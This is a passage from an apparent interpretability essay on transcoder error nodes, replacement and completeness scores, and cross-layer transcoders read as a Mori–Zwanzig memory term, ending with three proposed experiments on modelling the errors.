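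Both scores divide the absolute value of each contribution to a node by the sum of those absolute values, so the incoming shares sum to 1. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the prediction that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The *completeness score* is the share of each node's input that does not come directly from error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the prediction.

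Suppose the prediction gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and that feature gets 75% of its input from the prompt and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score gives the prediction a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so it is (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75)/(1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.78.

Zhuo and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. Their method, Cross-Layer TopK, keeps the 360 strongest features per token across the whole network, so difficult layers can have more active features than easy ones. Averaged over 100 prompts, the replacement score was 0.617 and the completeness score was 0.902. One would expect this gap if errors enter at every step. If each step loses 9.8% of the influence to errors, 0.617 of it remains after between four and five steps.

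These scores come from a transcoder that leaves 27% of the variance of the MLP outputs unexplained, so variance and influence are different measures. In another comparison from the same study, a JumpReLU transcoder had the worst reconstruction of the four versions tested, with 32% of the variance unexplained, but the second-best replacement score, 0.589. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to the transcoder's 452 active features per token, which give influence more paths that avoid the error nodes.

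Using absolute values is another weakness because it ignores cancellation. If two features contribute +5 and −5 to the prediction and an error node contributes +1, the error node receives only 1/11 of the influence, even though the features cancel and the total equals the error node's contribution.

### Influence and accuracy are different things

A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the replacement model would work without its error nodes. Shabalin and Piotrowski classify unexplained variance and the replacement score as measures of *reconstruction*. They measure *replacement* separately, by running the whole substitute network and comparing its predictions with the original's. The comparison uses top-token agreement and the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

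The two kinds of measure can rank methods in opposite orders. Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced each MLP with a simpler substitute that keeps only its most active neurons, typically a few dozen per token, and applies a trained linear map to the result. Across several models, this substitute had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but left more variance unexplained. Attribution graphs built from neurons also had lower replacement scores than those built from the Gemma Scope transcoders, but not lower than those built from TopK transcoders.

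They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. That is plausible, but the comparison favours the neurons because the linear map was trained partly to reduce the KL divergence, while transcoders are usually trained only to reconstruct activations. Training both substitutes on the same objective would be a fairer test.

In this study, the median replacement scores for nine public sets of transcoders ranged from 0.40 to 0.66. These scores measure influence, not the percentage of predictions that would stay the same without error nodes. The 50% agreement in the 18-layer model does measure that kind of percentage, so it can't be compared directly with Zhuo and colleagues' 0.617, which measures influence in a different model.

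The damage from removing errors also depends on where they are. Samuel Marks and co-workers, who built similar graphs from sparse autoencoders, found that removing residual-stream errors did far more harm than removing the errors of MLP and attention outputs. This makes sense because the residual stream contains everything earlier layers have added, whereas an MLP output is only one layer's addition.

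In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for malicious software. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the features behind the refusal came from. Most of the transcoder's training text was unlike this, and a noise model fitted to ordinary text would probably be wrong here too.

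### Cross-layer decoding as a memory term

An MLP has no memory, because its output depends only on its present input x(ℓ). But the present features a(ℓ) don't determine x(ℓ), so earlier features may help to predict the output. The exact output splits into

y(ℓ) = W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ) + [W(1→ℓ) a(1) + ... + W(ℓ−1→ℓ) a(ℓ−1)] + e(ℓ)

The first term depends on the present features, like a drift term, and the bracket depends on past features, like a memory term. The matrices W(k→ℓ) act as the memory kernel. Each matrix depends on both layers, k and ℓ, not just on the distance between them, as the discrete equation requires when a network's layers differ.

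The two equations match in form, but their coefficients generally differ, as with the merged molecular states, because training fits all the matrices together, whereas the Mori–Zwanzig procedure fits the present first and then works backwards through the past. With the encoders fixed and penalties ignored, the best joint fit leaves an error e(ℓ) uncorrelated with every feature at layer ℓ and all earlier layers. That is more than Mori's equation guarantees for its fluctuating term. But these transcoders have no constant term, so the average error need not be zero.

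Comparing a cross-layer transcoder with per-layer transcoders gives a rough test of memory, since the per-layer version has no contributions from earlier layers' features. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the graph for one prompt had a replacement score of 0.61 with cross-layer features and 0.37 with per-layer ones. At first sight, including memory appears to recover much of what the per-layer version leaves to error nodes.

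The completeness scores for the same prompt suggest otherwise, since they are nearly equal, at 0.80 with cross-layer features and 0.78 with per-layer ones. Cross-layer features mainly make the paths shorter. On another prompt, the average path from the input to the prediction had 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of the matching path length gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two prompts, but it comes close to both replacement scores. Most of the gap between them could arise because a shorter path has fewer places for an error to enter.

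Shorter paths need not reflect memory in the network. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph collapsed this chain into features at layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues note that this also hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. If the original model has that loop, the cross-layer graph is simpler but misrepresents the mechanism. Chains of repeated features may be common, because the residual stream grows and drowns out information that the network does not keep amplifying.

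For the same number of features, a cross-layer transcoder in a network with L layers has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues report that cross-layer transcoders do better on some measures and about equally well on others when both kinds are trained with the same amount of compute.

Sparsity also favours features that contribute to many layers. A feature that contributes to twenty layers counts as active only once, so training favours it over twenty separate features even if the network computes the twenty contributions separately. In Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder, the last layer had on average only 0.9 active features of its own per token, so its reconstruction relied heavily on earlier layers. A version with exactly ten active features in every layer would rely less on earlier layers, even though the MLP is the same. The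 apparent memory therefore depends on how many active features each layer is allowed of its own, much as a protein's memory depends on the chosen coordinate.

The cross-layer version has no clear advantage in a more direct comparison, which looks at how the two versions respond to disturbances. Ameisen and colleagues found broadly similar cosine similarities for both. The per-layer version had a smaller squared error after one layer, but its errors built up slightly faster over several layers.

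Shabalin and Piotrowski add preliminary evidence from public cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more closely a feature matches a single MLP neuron, the smaller the share of its output that goes to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. Towards the end of the network, features that match a neuron well still send about half their output (measured by the squared size of their decoder weights) to later layers, compared with more than 80% for most features that don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski think this suggests that the cross-layer connections are not faithful to the original computation.

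In the equation for the particle on springs, the memory term makes the force at time t depend on the velocity at an earlier time s, although nothing acts directly from s to t. The springs carry the influence, and the equation leaves them out. A cross-layer connection could likewise be a good statistical summary of something the unresolved part carries between two layers, even if showing it as a direct connection would be a serious fault in a wiring diagram. The existing comparisons don't test this, because they change the number of parameters, the length of the paths and the choice of features all at once.

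### Three proposed tests

Two literature searches found no published Mori–Zwanzig treatment of the errors of sparse autoencoders or replacement models. The following tests are proposals.

One experiment would try to predict transcoder errors from present features and then past ones. It would use transcoders trained separately for each layer and record their errors and feature strengths on a large body of text. The step-by-step regression from the turbulence model would then fit the error at layer ℓ first to the features at layer ℓ, then to those at layer ℓ−1, and so on. All scores should come from texts not used for fitting. Because attention moves information between positions, the past features should include those at earlier tokens.

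Whatever the present features predict belongs in the drift, and any further predictive power from past features is memory. A control is to repeat the fit with past features taken from unrelated texts, which should add nothing. The regressions by Engels and colleagues are the nearest existing result, but they were linear and went back only one layer. Cross-layer transcoders are less suitable for this test because their training has already used the linear part of the memory.

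The remainder should be uncorrelated with the features at the starting layer, as under Mori's projection, and ideally should also meet Zwanzig's stricter condition. With 32,768 features in a layer, about 330 would pass a 1% significance test by chance, so a long list of significant correlations would prove little. A better test is to train a new predictor on the remainder and see whether it beats chance on fresh text.

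The same data would show whether the remainders at different layers are correlated. If they are, a noise model would still be possible, but the noise would have to be coloured, as Quemy's simulations of Pythia suggest.

Another test is to replace the error nodes with random draws. The network keeps any drift and memory found in the first test, and Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the remaining errors take the place of those errors. The outputs can then be compared with those from exact errors and from errors set to zero. The draws have to preserve correlations between layers. For a model the size of Qwen3-8B, the errors at one token have 36 × 4,096 = 147,456 components, and their covariance matrix has about 11 billion distinct entries, so it needs some compression. A useful alternative is to borrow the complete set of errors from another token. If borrowed errors work and Gaussian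 ones don't, the shape of the distribution matters.

To test whether random errors improve the output, the comparison should average the predicted probabilities over many draws rather than rely on the top prediction from one. A random vector is usually further from the true error than zero is, so one noisy run may well agree with the original less often than a run with the errors set to zero. Random draws could still improve the statistics over many runs. Suppose a feature becomes active when its input exceeds 1, the known contributions add up to 0.8, and the errors add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. With the errors set to zero, the feature never becomes active. With random draws it is active 34% of the time, which is the right frequency if the noise model is correct, though the draws contain no information about which texts should activate it.

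### Is modelling the error a way of explaining it?

All three tests could succeed without explaining how the network works. A perfect noise model would give the right distribution of errors for the scrambled request, but it would not explain how Haiku recognised the request as harmful. It could even do harm if it led researchers to accept an error that contained an undiscovered mechanism. Physicists can replace the water with noise because they don't need to know which molecule hit the grain, but someone studying a refusal needs to know what happened on that prompt.

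This objection is right for explanations of single prompts. There, the noise part of an error model can only be used to estimate how uncertain an explanation is. This has some value, since one could redraw the errors many times and check whether a supposed path through the graph still leads to the same prediction. A path that does so in most draws is more trustworthy than one that depends on a particular error vector.

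The memory part makes the error respond to features instead of staying constant, so it can predict how the error changes under interventions. One could test these predictions by repeating the experiment of Ameisen and colleagues, disturbing an earlier feature and letting the fitted drift and memory terms update the error nodes. If the normalised mean squared error after one layer fell well below 0.4, the fitted terms would have captured part of how the network responds, though not the route by which the influence travels. If it stayed at 0.4, they would describe only which errors and features tend to occur together in text.
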